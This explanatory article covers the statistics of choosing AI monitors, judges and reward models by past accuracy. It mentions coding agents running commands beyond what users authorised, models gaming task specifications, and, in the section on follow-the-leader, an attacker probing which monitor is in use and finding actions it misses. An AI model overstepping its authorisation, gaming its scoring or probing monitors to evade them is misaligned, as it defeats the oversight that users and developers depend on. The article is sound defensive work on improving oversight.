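# Selecting among rival AI evaluators, monitors and reward models by past accuracy

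## What does it mean to choose an AI evaluator by its track record?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the output or behaviour of another AI system. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on evaluators because these models write more text and take more actions than people can check. A developer can usually find several evaluators for the same job, and their verdicts on the same cases differ. One way to choose among them is to test each on cases where the correct verdict is already known and rely on the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Statistics, machine learning and the philosophy of induction all bear on how far this practice justifies trusting the chosen evaluator on new cases.

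Evaluators have different names depending on their use. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade an answer or choose the better of two. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade the replies of 18 language models to health questions adapted for Japan. For each of 1,022 criteria across 79 consultations, the judge decided whether the reply met the criterion.

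A monitor watches a running system and flags suspect inputs, outputs or actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can run commands and delete files. The monitor stands in for the user's approval. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and blocks commands that go beyond what the user authorised.

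A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and developers use the scores to train another model or to pick among its answers. In the training method *LASeR* (2024), reward models sort answers into chosen and rejected, and the language model is then trained to favour the chosen ones. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as a logistic regression on differences in score. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers a is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). An answer that scores one point higher is therefore predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Since a single score means nothing by itself, developers check a reward model partly by how often it scores the preferred answer higher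 in pairs that they kept out of its training.

A developer can easily get rival evaluators by prompting models from different companies, rewording the prompt, changing the threshold at which a monitor flags, or downloading reward models that other groups have published. Some of their disagreement comes from how they were built. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models on answers to 977 prompts and finds that they tend to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models do. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), reward models ranked the same list of items, and the average Kendall's tau between two of them was 0.55. Tau runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, so at 0.55, ignoring ties, two models put about 22 of every 100 pairs of items in opposite orders.

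Judges sometimes agree much better than that. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on legal work at the level of a magistrate, ranked the models almost identically, with a mean tau of 0.913. But a ranking averages over many answers, so it can hold steady while single verdicts change, and a monitor that must allow or block one command depends on a single verdict. Hisada and colleagues graded identical replies against two versions of their criteria, one machine-translated and one adapted to Japanese medicine. The two rankings were close (tau 0.817), but the verdict flipped on 17.7% of the criteria that differed between versions, compared with 7.3% from the noise of grading again.

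### How a developer computes a record

To count an evaluator's mistakes, a developer compares its verdicts with reference labels. A case's reference label is the verdict the developer takes as correct, whether it comes from a person, a test or another AI. This label can be open to dispute. For example, two physicians separately judged the same 911 items for JHealthBench-L and agreed on 75.6% of them, and a further review settled the rest.

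Agreement among evaluators is a poor substitute for a record of accuracy, because an evaluator can agree with the majority and still be wrong by human experts' standards. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When judges compared responses to the same hateful post, the language model OLMo 2 32B had a mean kappa of 0.390 with other language models but only 0.107 with human experts. The gap nearly closed when judges scored responses one at a time, partly because many models gave everything the same score.

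The loss of a verdict is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the verdict was. A right-or-wrong verdict has a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If monitors answer in probabilities, a developer might assign a loss of 0.8 to a monitor that put an 80% chance of misconduct on a harmless case. An evaluator's track record is its losses so far on cases with reference labels. When losses are only 0 or 1, its accuracy is the share of those cases it got right, which equals 1 minus its average loss. The developer chooses from a pool of N evaluators, using a selection rule that turns their track records into a choice or a weighting of evaluators.

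Here is an invented record for a pool of two monitors and ten transcripts. Each transcript is the log of one task that an AI agent carried out.

| Transcript | Reference label | Monitor A | Loss of A | Monitor B | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | acceptable | 0 |
| 2 | unacceptable | acceptable | 1 | unacceptable | 0 |
| 3 | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | unacceptable | 1 |
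| 4 | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | acceptable | 0 |
| 5 | unacceptable | unacceptable | 0 | unacceptable | 0 |
| 6 | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | acceptable | 0 |
| 7 | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | unacceptable | 1 |
| 8 | unacceptable | acceptable | 1 | unacceptable | 0 |
| 9 | acceptable | acceptable | 0 | acceptable | 0 |
| 10 | unacceptable | unacceptable | 0 | unacceptable | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 2 |

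Both monitors are 80% accurate, but they make different kinds of errors. Monitor A missed two of the four unacceptable transcripts (a 50% miss rate) and raised no false alarms. Monitor B caught all four but wrongly flagged two of the six acceptable ones (a 33% false alarm rate).

Two evaluators can be almost equally accurate overall but make different kinds of errors. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers that people had labelled. Two of the judges, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, agreed with the human labels in 70.05% and 70.02% of cases. Averaged over the possible verdicts, Qwen3-8B identified 65% of the cases that deserved a given verdict, compared with 58% for GLM-4-9B. By the same kind of average, GLM-4-9B was more often right when it gave a verdict.

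Accuracy can also favour the evaluator that a developer would rather not have. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges at Meta on 1,000 labelled cases, 83 of them violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms; judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge B is more accurate, by 90% to 85%. The paper argues for balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless cases cleared. On that measure judge A leads by 0.81 to 0.75. The argument is good for the paper's purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave, because a judge shrinks any true difference in that rate by a factor equal to its catch rate minus its false alarm rate. Balanced accuracy ranks judges by that factor.

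A developer who wants to block violations has a different problem, but balanced accuracy is not neutral there either. With 83 violations and 917 harmless cases, it counts one miss as much as 11 false alarms, while plain accuracy counts them equally. The two judges' total losses are equal when a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, so the choice between them depends on whether the developer considers a miss more or less than four times as bad. Those weights belong in the loss, for instance 1 for a miss and 0.25 for a false alarm, before anyone adds up a record.

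The example from here on is larger: a developer has ten monitors and 10,000 agent transcripts, which arrive one after another, and each monitor judges each transcript acceptable or not. N is 10, every loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and each monitor's total after the last transcript is between 0 and 10,000. A monitor that errs on 600 transcripts has a total loss of 600 and an accuracy of 94%. If only 200 of the transcripts are unacceptable, a monitor that approves everything scores higher, at 98%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly warns that judges agree with one another at a high rate when nearly every verdict is "safe", and that this agreement means very little.

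### From a record to a choice

The simplest selection rule is to choose the monitor with the lowest total loss. A developer can apply it once, at the end of a test, or reapply it after each new case, which is called "follow the leader". When records are as short as those in the small table, the leader is determined mostly by noise. Monitor B leads after transcript 2, the two are tied after transcript 3, monitor A leads after transcript 7, and they are tied again after transcript 8.

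Another rule keeps all ten monitors and gives each a weight that shrinks as its losses add up. The developer flags a transcript when the monitors that flag it hold more than half the total weight. Cruder ways of pooling judgments can also do fairly well. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' use of software tools, found that a jury of six judges matched the best single judge, at 82.5% on the hard tasks when the judges had the correct answer. The jury required running six judges instead of one, but nobody had to know beforehand which judge was best.

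A developer can also choose a different evaluator for each kind of case. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. They paired every instance of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart, so a monitor's overall error rate is the average of its miss rate and false alarm rate. With a prompt that asked for a bare yes or no, Gemini 2.5 Flash erred on 23% of the cases about safety and permission violations, and GPT-4o-mini on 39%. On cases about sycophancy and bias, where outside cues such as a user's stated opinion sway the answer, the figures were 21% and 27%. GPT-4o-mini did better on specification gaming, where a model exploits loopholes in how its task is scored, with an error rate of 34% against 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap is small, but GPT-4o-mini also did better on these cases under the two other prompts that the researchers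 tried. A developer with access to both models would do better to send the gaming cases to GPT-4o-mini and the rest to Gemini.

Some methods for reward models already work this way. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) picks one reward model for each pair of answers and updates how it picks as training proceeds. The drawback is that each choice rests on fewer past cases. If the 10,000 transcripts fall evenly into 20 kinds, each monitor has a record of only 500 cases of any one kind.

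### Was best, will be best, good enough

Once the developer has fixed the reference labels and the loss, finding which candidate was best takes only arithmetic. In the example of the ten monitors, the developer adds up each monitor's losses and compares the ten totals. But developers usually want to know which candidate will be best and whether it is good enough, and neither follows from the totals alone.

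A developer needs the evaluator that will be best on transcripts nobody has labelled yet, and a lead on one set of cases does not always carry over to another. *FairJudge* reports that, apart from the judges its researchers trained themselves, Qwen2.5-72B did best on their human-labelled set, with 72.8% agreement against 66.8% for JudgeLM-7B. On a second benchmark, JudgeLM-7B led by 69.6% to 67.5%. Yang and colleagues built that benchmark from records in the style of JudgeLM's own data, which may have helped JudgeLM-7B. A developer's next batch of cases can favour one candidate in the same way, with less warning.

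The practical worry reflects a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Logic does not guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and anyone who argues that it will because it always has is assuming what they need to prove. Meta-induction, which bases predictions on the observed success of competing prediction methods, is a modern attempt to answer Hume.

Judging whether the best candidate is good enough requires a standard from outside the pool. Even if all ten monitors in a pool are bad, one of them will still have the lowest total loss. Selection rules come with guarantees about regret, which is the rule's total loss minus that of the single evaluator that did best in hindsight. If every evaluator in the pool is bad, a rule with low regret will still do about as badly as the best of them.

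A monitor can be better than the alternative and still not be good enough, as Anthropic's monitor shows. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. Anthropic calls that a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all approval prompts, and arguably a step back for those who checked every command carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor directly with people. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, and the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the margin is so wide that the monitor probably did do better than the testers. Even so, 110 dangerous commands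 got past both, and whether that is tolerable depends on what such a command could destroy. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, which assumes that they will review more carefully than the testers did.

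## How many checked cases does it take to tell two evaluators apart?

The simplest setting is a fixed test set. The developer labels n cases once, scores every evaluator on all of them and picks the one with the fewest errors. Suppose also that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each test case is a separate draw from one unchanging source and that future cases will come from the same source.

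Under that assumption, each evaluator has a true error rate, which is its average loss over the whole source. Its error rate on the test set is an estimate of that true rate. One evaluator can beat another on the test set just because the cases drawn happened to suit it. How much a measured rate can differ from the true rate by chance depends on n.

### A guarantee for the winner

By Hoeffding's inequality, if losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a single evaluator's measured error rate on n cases exceeds its true rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).

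To prove this, let S be the sum, over the n cases, of each case's loss minus the true error rate, and let λ be a positive number. If the measured rate is too high by ε or more, exp(λS) is at least exp(λnε). Since exp(λS) is never negative, the probability of this is at most its mean divided by exp(λnε), by Markov's inequality. The cases are independent, so the mean of exp(λS) is a product of n means, one per case, and for losses between 0 and 1 each of these is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

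The same argument covers a measured rate that is too low, so the chance of an error of ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With N evaluators, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. This step, the union bound, holds even if the evaluators all tend to fail on the same cases. Setting 2N exp(−2nε²) equal to δ, the failure probability that the developer will tolerate, and solving for ε gives

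ε = sqrt(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, all N measured error rates are within ε of the true ones. The evaluator with the lowest measured error rate could then have a true rate up to ε higher than measured, while the best evaluator's true rate could be up to ε lower than measured, so the chosen evaluator's true error rate is at most 2ε above the best.

For ten monitors, 10,000 transcripts and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 30,000 transcripts, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. The margin grows slowly as monitors are added. With 1,000 monitors instead of ten, it is 4.6 points on 10,000 transcripts.

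Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary most by chance. If all ten monitors err on about 5% of transcripts, the normal approximation to the binomial distribution cuts the 3.5 points to about 1.2. A test this cautious can require many observations. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) used a test built on Hoeffding's inequality to sort simulated safe streams of outcomes from harmful ones, with rates 2.5, 5 or 10 points from a 15% threshold. The simulation also varied how common the affected group was and how many outcomes went unobserved. The test sorted the streams reliably within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 resulting settings.

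### What the i.i.d. assumption contributes

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an evaluator's error rate on the test cases is likely to be from its error rate on the distribution they came from. Applying that bound to next month's transcripts requires assuming that they are i.i.d. draws from the same distribution, which no amount of labelling can establish. If the developer replaces the agent after the test, a million labelled transcripts from the old agent give a very precise estimate of the evaluator's error rate on that agent, but its error rate on the new one may be different. The guarantees in the next section don't need this assumption, but they bound regret rather than error rates.

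The ranking of the judges in *FairJudge* changed from one test set to another, and a larger first set would not have revealed this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. With ties excluded, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.8 points on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences between two answers, but by 30 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

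Cases in a test set may also not be independent of each other, and the set then holds less information than its size suggests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to separate the models in fourth and fifth place if the questions were independent. But the gap between those models came mostly from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. Agent transcripts probably have the same problem. A hundred transcripts of one agent making similar edits to one codebase may hold only as much information as a handful of independent cases.

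### Comparing evaluators on the same cases

If two monitors judge the same transcripts, the developer can compare them far more sharply than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose monitor C errs on 600 of the 10,000 transcripts and monitor D on 540, and that they share 460 of those errors:

| | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C right | 9,320 | 80 |
| C wrong | 140 | 460 |

The 9,780 transcripts on which both monitors are right or both are wrong add the same loss to each total, so they don't help show which monitor is better. On the other 220, only one monitor is right. If C and D were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the right one, and D would be right on about 110 of these, give or take 15. D was right on 140, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. This calculation is McNemar's test (1947).

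Suppose the developer had instead tested C and D on separate sets of 10,000 transcripts and got the same error rates, 6.0% and 5.4%. Each rate would have its own sampling noise, and a gap of 0.6 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the monitors were equally accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 23,400 transcripts for each monitor, compared with about 4,800 in total if both monitors were tested on the same transcripts.

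How many fewer questions a paired test needs depends on how often the evaluators fail on the same questions. Kotawala compared five language models in pairs on four tasks, for 40 comparisons in all. The unpaired formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an earlier guide to planning the size of such tests, required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

Comparing two monitors can take even fewer labels. If they give the same verdict on a transcript, they have the same loss whatever the truth is, so labeling it doesn't help to show which is better. When only two verdicts are possible and the monitors disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The developer therefore needs labels for only the 220 transcripts on which C and D disagree to find out which is better. Those labels alone would not show how accurate either monitor is overall.

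*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the smallest gap that a paired test will detect 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 × sqrt(share/n), where share is the fraction of cases on which one evaluator is right and the other wrong, and n is the number of cases checked. In the paper's example, two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. For C and D, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.4.

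These figures are for a single comparison planned in advance. Ten monitors make 45 pairs, and at least one pair is likely to look different by luck. Kotawala calculated that correcting for all 45 takes about 2.14 times as many cases, which raises the requirement for C and D from 4,800 to about 10,300. A developer who checks the totals as transcripts come in and stops once the lead looks convincing needs a similar correction, because each check is another chance for a convincing lead to appear by luck. For a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, Kotawala put this correction at 2.15 times as many cases.

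### How firm are published rankings?

Evaluations that rely on an AI judge typically report one figure with no confidence interval, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Norman and colleagues report their main results this way, although the results rest on about 541,000 judgements. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on JudgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, a lead of about three of the benchmark's 350 items. Even if Gemini was right on every item where the two differed, one of two equally accurate judges would win all three by chance one time in four. Opus was ahead on Cohen's kappa, by 0.875 to 0.841. Gemini's lower list price, $2 per million input tokens against $5 for Opus, is a better reason to pick it than its lead in accuracy.

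The ranking is much firmer over larger distances. Qwen 3 8B, at 64.5%, is plainly a worse judge of these items than either.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on the preferences of individual users, reports confidence intervals. With between 767 and 1,074 questions in each domain, they extend about 3 points either side of a model's accuracy. The paper concludes that its rankings are statistically robust, but that is too strong for models with similar accuracy. If exactly one of two reward models is right on 200 of 1,000 questions, a paired test can reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 4 points or more.

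Rankings that judges produce have the same weakness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges rank ten language models and repeated every verdict ten times with identical settings. Depending on the judge, between two and seven of the nine pairs of adjacent models were statistically indistinguishable. Between runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. But Ayyagari attributes the indistinguishable pairs mainly to the limited number of prompts. Running a judge ten times on 500 prompts averages out the variation between runs but doesn't add prompts.

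### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all ten monitors have a true accuracy of 94% and the developer tests them on 1,000 transcripts. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about 0.75 points. If the monitors' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 95.2%, and the developer will report that figure for a monitor no better than the rest. This overestimate, which statisticians call the winner's curse, falls to about 0.4 points with 10,000 transcripts.

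The top scorer is still the best guess at which monitor to use, so the bias matters only if the developer also wants to know whether that monitor is good enough. The developer can correct for it by scoring the winner again on fresh cases from the same source. Because those cases had no part in the choice, the new score is right on average. Its margin of error is also smaller than the formula gives for ten candidates, since N is now 1. On 10,000 fresh transcripts, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 points of the truth with 95% probability. If the developer dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same cases, that is selecting again, and the cases no longer count as fresh.

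Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the bias on 14 benchmarks that rank language models. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high on average.

They also propose a correction for developers who cannot spare a second set of labels. The developer randomly draws m of the n available tasks, with m smaller than n and repeats allowed, picks the winner on those tasks, and records how far its score on the draw exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess over many draws, multiplied by sqrt(m/n), estimates the bias. In the split-half test, this correction reduced the error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

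On the full benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models. It was 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Checking the chosen evaluator on fresh cases corrects for lucky results on the original ones, but it does not help if acting on the choice changes the cases. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts held-out outcomes well, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. Always choosing the treatment with the best predicted outcome shifts decisions to a region where the model is badly wrong.

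### Rare dangers and unequal costs

If 1 transcript in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 transcripts contain about ten dangerous ones. Suppose monitor E catches eight of the ten and monitor F catches six. If E catches everything F does, they differ on only two transcripts, and if the monitors were equally good, one of them would catch both half the time. If their catches overlap as little as possible, E alone catches four and F alone catches two, which is even weaker evidence that E is better. The exact 95% interval for the true catch rate is 44% to 97% for E and 26% to 88% for F.

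Even an evaluator with a perfect score on ten cases could have a substantial error rate. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a collection match a query, sets an upper bound on the match rate when a sample contains no matches. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no matches in n independent draws is (1 − r)^n. The bound is the highest rate at which that chance is still 10%, or about 2.3/n for large n. If a monitor missed none of ten dangerous transcripts, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 21% on its miss rate.

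If E really catches 80% of dangerous transcripts and F catches 60%, and their misses are independent, a paired test needs about 80 dangerous transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is dangerous, the developer would have to label about 80,000 to find that many. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a tool that scans transcripts for violations. Testing the tool on 100 true violations would estimate its catch rate to within about 8.5 percentage points if that rate is near 85%, but finding that many violations may be the main difficulty, according to the paper.

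A developer can avoid this problem by collecting or staging dangerous transcripts and measuring the catch rate on those alone. The i.i.d. assumption then has to hold for the dangerous transcripts separately, and attacks that a safety team writes quickly may be easier to spot than real ones.

Total errors are a particularly poor guide here because false alarms far outnumber misses. Suppose E wrongly flags 300 of the harmless transcripts and F wrongly flags 100. E then makes 302 errors and F makes 104, so F is more accurate, by 99.0% to 97.0%. But if one miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, E's errors do as much harm as 2,300 false alarms and F's as much as 4,100. E is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. However, this reversal depends on E's two extra catches, which could easily be luck, while the 200 extra false alarms are almost certainly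 a real difference. The more heavily the developer weights misses, the more the decision depends on the few cases that give the weakest evidence of which monitor is better.

The break-even point also depends on how common dangerous transcripts are. If E's and F's rates stay the same but 1 transcript in 100 is dangerous, E is better once a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm. On a test set where half the transcripts are dangerous, E also has the higher plain accuracy, 88.5% to F's 79.5%. Collot and colleagues point out that precision and F1, two other common scores for classifiers, also depend on the mix of cases. A developer who has added extra dangerous transcripts to a test set should therefore measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. The expected loss per transcript is then the frequency of dangerous transcripts in real use times the miss rate times the loss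 from a miss, plus the frequency of harmless transcripts times the false alarm rate times the loss from a false alarm.

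## What does a regret bound guarantee?

A developer whose agent changes every few weeks cannot assume that cases are i.i.d. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, makes no assumption about where the cases come from. Its guarantee is more modest in return. A good selection rule does nearly as well as the best evaluator in the pool on the cases that actually arise.

The theory describes a repeated game. Each round has four steps:

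1. Every evaluator gives its verdict on a new case.
2. The selection rule looks at these verdicts and at the track records, and gives a verdict of its own.
3. The developer learns the reference label.
4. The developer adds each evaluator's loss to its total, and the rule's loss to the rule's total.

The bound holds even if the kind of case changes partway through, or if an opponent who knows the selection rule picks cases to make it fail. However, step 3 assumes that every case eventually gets a label, and few developers can afford to label them all.

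No rule can guarantee a low error rate in such a game, because if a fair coin decides each label, every rule errs half the time on average. The evaluators also have no true error rates, because the cases don't come from a fixed source. The standard textbook on the subject, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, therefore measures performance by total loss over many cases. If L is the rule's total loss after n cases and L* is the best evaluator's, the regret is L − L*. A rule succeeds if its average regret, (L − L*)/n, shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the cases are.

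Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging a decision by how far it falls short of the best decision in hindsight. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and found a randomised rule whose average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Vovk (1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) introduced the game with a pool of experts.

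### Why follow the leader can fail

Suppose two monitors disagree on every transcript, and the developer follows the leader, using whichever monitor has made fewer errors so far and the first monitor when they are tied. The first monitor is wrong on transcript 1, so the developer switches to the second. The second is wrong on transcript 2, which ties them again, so the developer returns to the first, which is wrong on transcript 3. If this pattern continues for 10,000 transcripts, follow the leader errs 10,000 times and each monitor errs 5,000 times. In general, over n transcripts, the rule errs n times and the better monitor errs at most n/2 times.

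The way ties are broken does not cause this regret. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one expert starts with a loss of 1/2, so no ties occur afterwards, and the regret is still about n/2.

Following the leader can do worse with a larger pool. Suppose that on each transcript, only the current leader among ten monitors is wrong. The errors then rotate through the pool, and after 10,000 transcripts each monitor has made 1,000 of them. Every monitor is 90% accurate, yet a developer who followed the leader would have been wrong on every transcript, even though a majority vote would have been right on all of them.

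Ordinary data will rarely follow this pattern, but an attacker could produce something close to it. An attacker who can tell which monitor the developer is using can look for actions that it misses, then do the same with the next monitor when the developer replaces it.

The two-monitor construction also defeats every other deterministic rule that must answer yes or no. Suppose one monitor approves every transcript and the other flags every transcript. An opponent who knows the rule can predict each verdict and make the opposite label correct, so the rule always errs. Exactly one of the two monitors errs on each transcript, so the better one errs on at most half of them, and the rule's average regret is at least 1/2. A rule can do better only if it gives graded verdicts or chooses at random.

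### Exponential weights, step by step

Exponential weights starts every evaluator at a weight of 1. After each case, the developer multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. An evaluator with a total loss of 5 has a weight of exp(−5η). If η is close to zero, the weights stay almost equal for a long time. If η is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the evaluator with the lowest total loss, and the rule becomes follow the leader.

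Suppose there are three monitors, G, H and J, and η is ln 2, or about 0.69, so that each error halves a monitor's weight. The rule's answer is the share of the total weight held by the monitors that flag the transcript. Its loss is the absolute difference between that answer and the truth, which is 1 if the transcript is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable.

| Transcript | Weights of G, H, J | Monitors that flag it | Rule's answer | Reference label | Rule's loss |
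|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | G, J | 0.67 | unacceptable | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 1 | J | 0.40 | acceptable | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | G, J | 0.75 | unacceptable | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | G | 0.57 | acceptable | 0.57 |

H missed transcript 1, so its weight is halved for the second round. Only J flags transcript 2, and J holds 1 of the 2.5 units of weight, so the rule's answer is 0.40. After four transcripts, G and J have made one error each and H has made two. The rule's total loss is 1.55, so its regret is 0.55.

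In every row, the rule's loss equals the share of weight on the monitors that were wrong, which is the weighted average of the monitors' losses. The proof of the regret bound uses this equality.

### The proof

The proof tracks the total weight of the pool, W, which starts at N. It compares a lower bound on W with an upper bound.

The best evaluator's weight gives a lower limit on the total weight W. After n cases that weight is exp(−ηL*), and the total cannot be less than any one evaluator's weight, so W ≥ exp(−ηL*).

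The upper limit on W comes from the rule's own losses. Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the pool. Let m be the weighted average loss in that round, which is also the rule's loss. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality used the fact that if a quantity X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, the mean of exp(λ(X − m)) is at most exp(λ²/8). With λ = −η, the factor is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), so after n rounds W ≤ N exp(−ηL + nη²/8).

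Putting the two limits together gives exp(−ηL*) ≤ N exp(−ηL + nη²/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves

L − L* ≤ ln N/η + nη/8.

The first term is the price of starting with equal weights, and a slow learning rate makes it large. The second is the price of reacting to each loss, and a fast learning rate makes it large. They are equal at η = sqrt(8 ln N/n), which is also where their sum is smallest, and the bound becomes

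L − L* ≤ sqrt(n ln N/2).

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves the same theorem with the same constants. The proof assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses the cases.

For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, the best learning rate is about 0.043. Each error then reduces a monitor's weight by about 4%, so a monitor with 16 more errors than another has about half as much weight. The regret bound is sqrt(10,000 × ln 10/2), or about 107. If the best monitor errs 500 times, the rule's total loss is at most about 607, an error rate of 6.1%. If the best monitor errs 4,500 times, the loss is at most about 4,607, or 46.1%. The regret bound is the same in both cases, but in the second, even the best monitor is little better than tossing a coin, which would err 50% of the time.

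The bound depends only weakly on the size of the pool. With 1,000 monitors instead of ten, it rises from 107 errors to 186. As a share of transcripts, it depends much more on the length of the record. For ten monitors, the bound is about 11 percentage points with 100 transcripts (11 errors), about one point with 10,000, and a tenth of a point with a million.

### Averages and random choices

An answer of 0.57 is fine if the developer wants a probability, but it doesn't help software that must either run a command or block it.

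If the rule may answer with a probability and the loss function is convex, it can report the weighted average of the evaluators' answers. Under a convex loss, the loss of the weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the individual losses. For example, suppose two monitors with equal weight put the chance of misconduct at 0.2 and 0.8, and the transcript turns out unacceptable. Under squared error, their losses are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while the combined answer of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The regret bound then holds on every sequence, even if the opponent sees the rule's answer before choosing the label.

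When the answer must be yes or no, the developer can draw one monitor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and use its verdict. The chance of an error is then the share of weight on the monitors that are wrong. This is the loss in the table, so the same proof bounds the expected number of errors. In the example of ten monitors, the developer expects at most about 107 more errors than the best monitor made. The actual count varies, with a standard deviation of at most about 25 if the expected count is 607 and the transcripts don't depend on earlier draws.

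Random choice works only if the opponent fixes the case and its label without knowing the current draw. Orabona allows the opponent to know the weights and every past draw. A developer can keep the current draw unknown by choosing a new monitor at random for each transcript, after the agent has acted. Drawing one monitor each morning and keeping it all day doesn't meet the condition, because an attacker can find out during the day which monitor is in use.

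Even with fresh draws, regret compares the rule with the best monitor's score on the transcripts that occurred. If the agent adapts to being blocked, using that monitor from the start would have produced different transcripts, and the bound does not cover the monitor's performance on those.

A developer who dislikes random verdicts can flag a transcript whenever the monitors flagging it hold at least half the weight. Littlestone and Warmuth called this the weighted majority algorithm. Every time it errs, at least half the total weight was on monitors that were wrong. If each error multiplies a monitor's weight by β, which is exp(−η) in the earlier notation, the total weight falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. The same comparison with the best monitor's weight then gives

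errors ≤ (ln N + L* ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

For ten monitors, the best of which errs 500 times, a well-chosen β of 0.87 gives at most 1,070 errors, compared with the bound of 607 for random choice. The opponent described above can force this factor of about two because the method is predictable.

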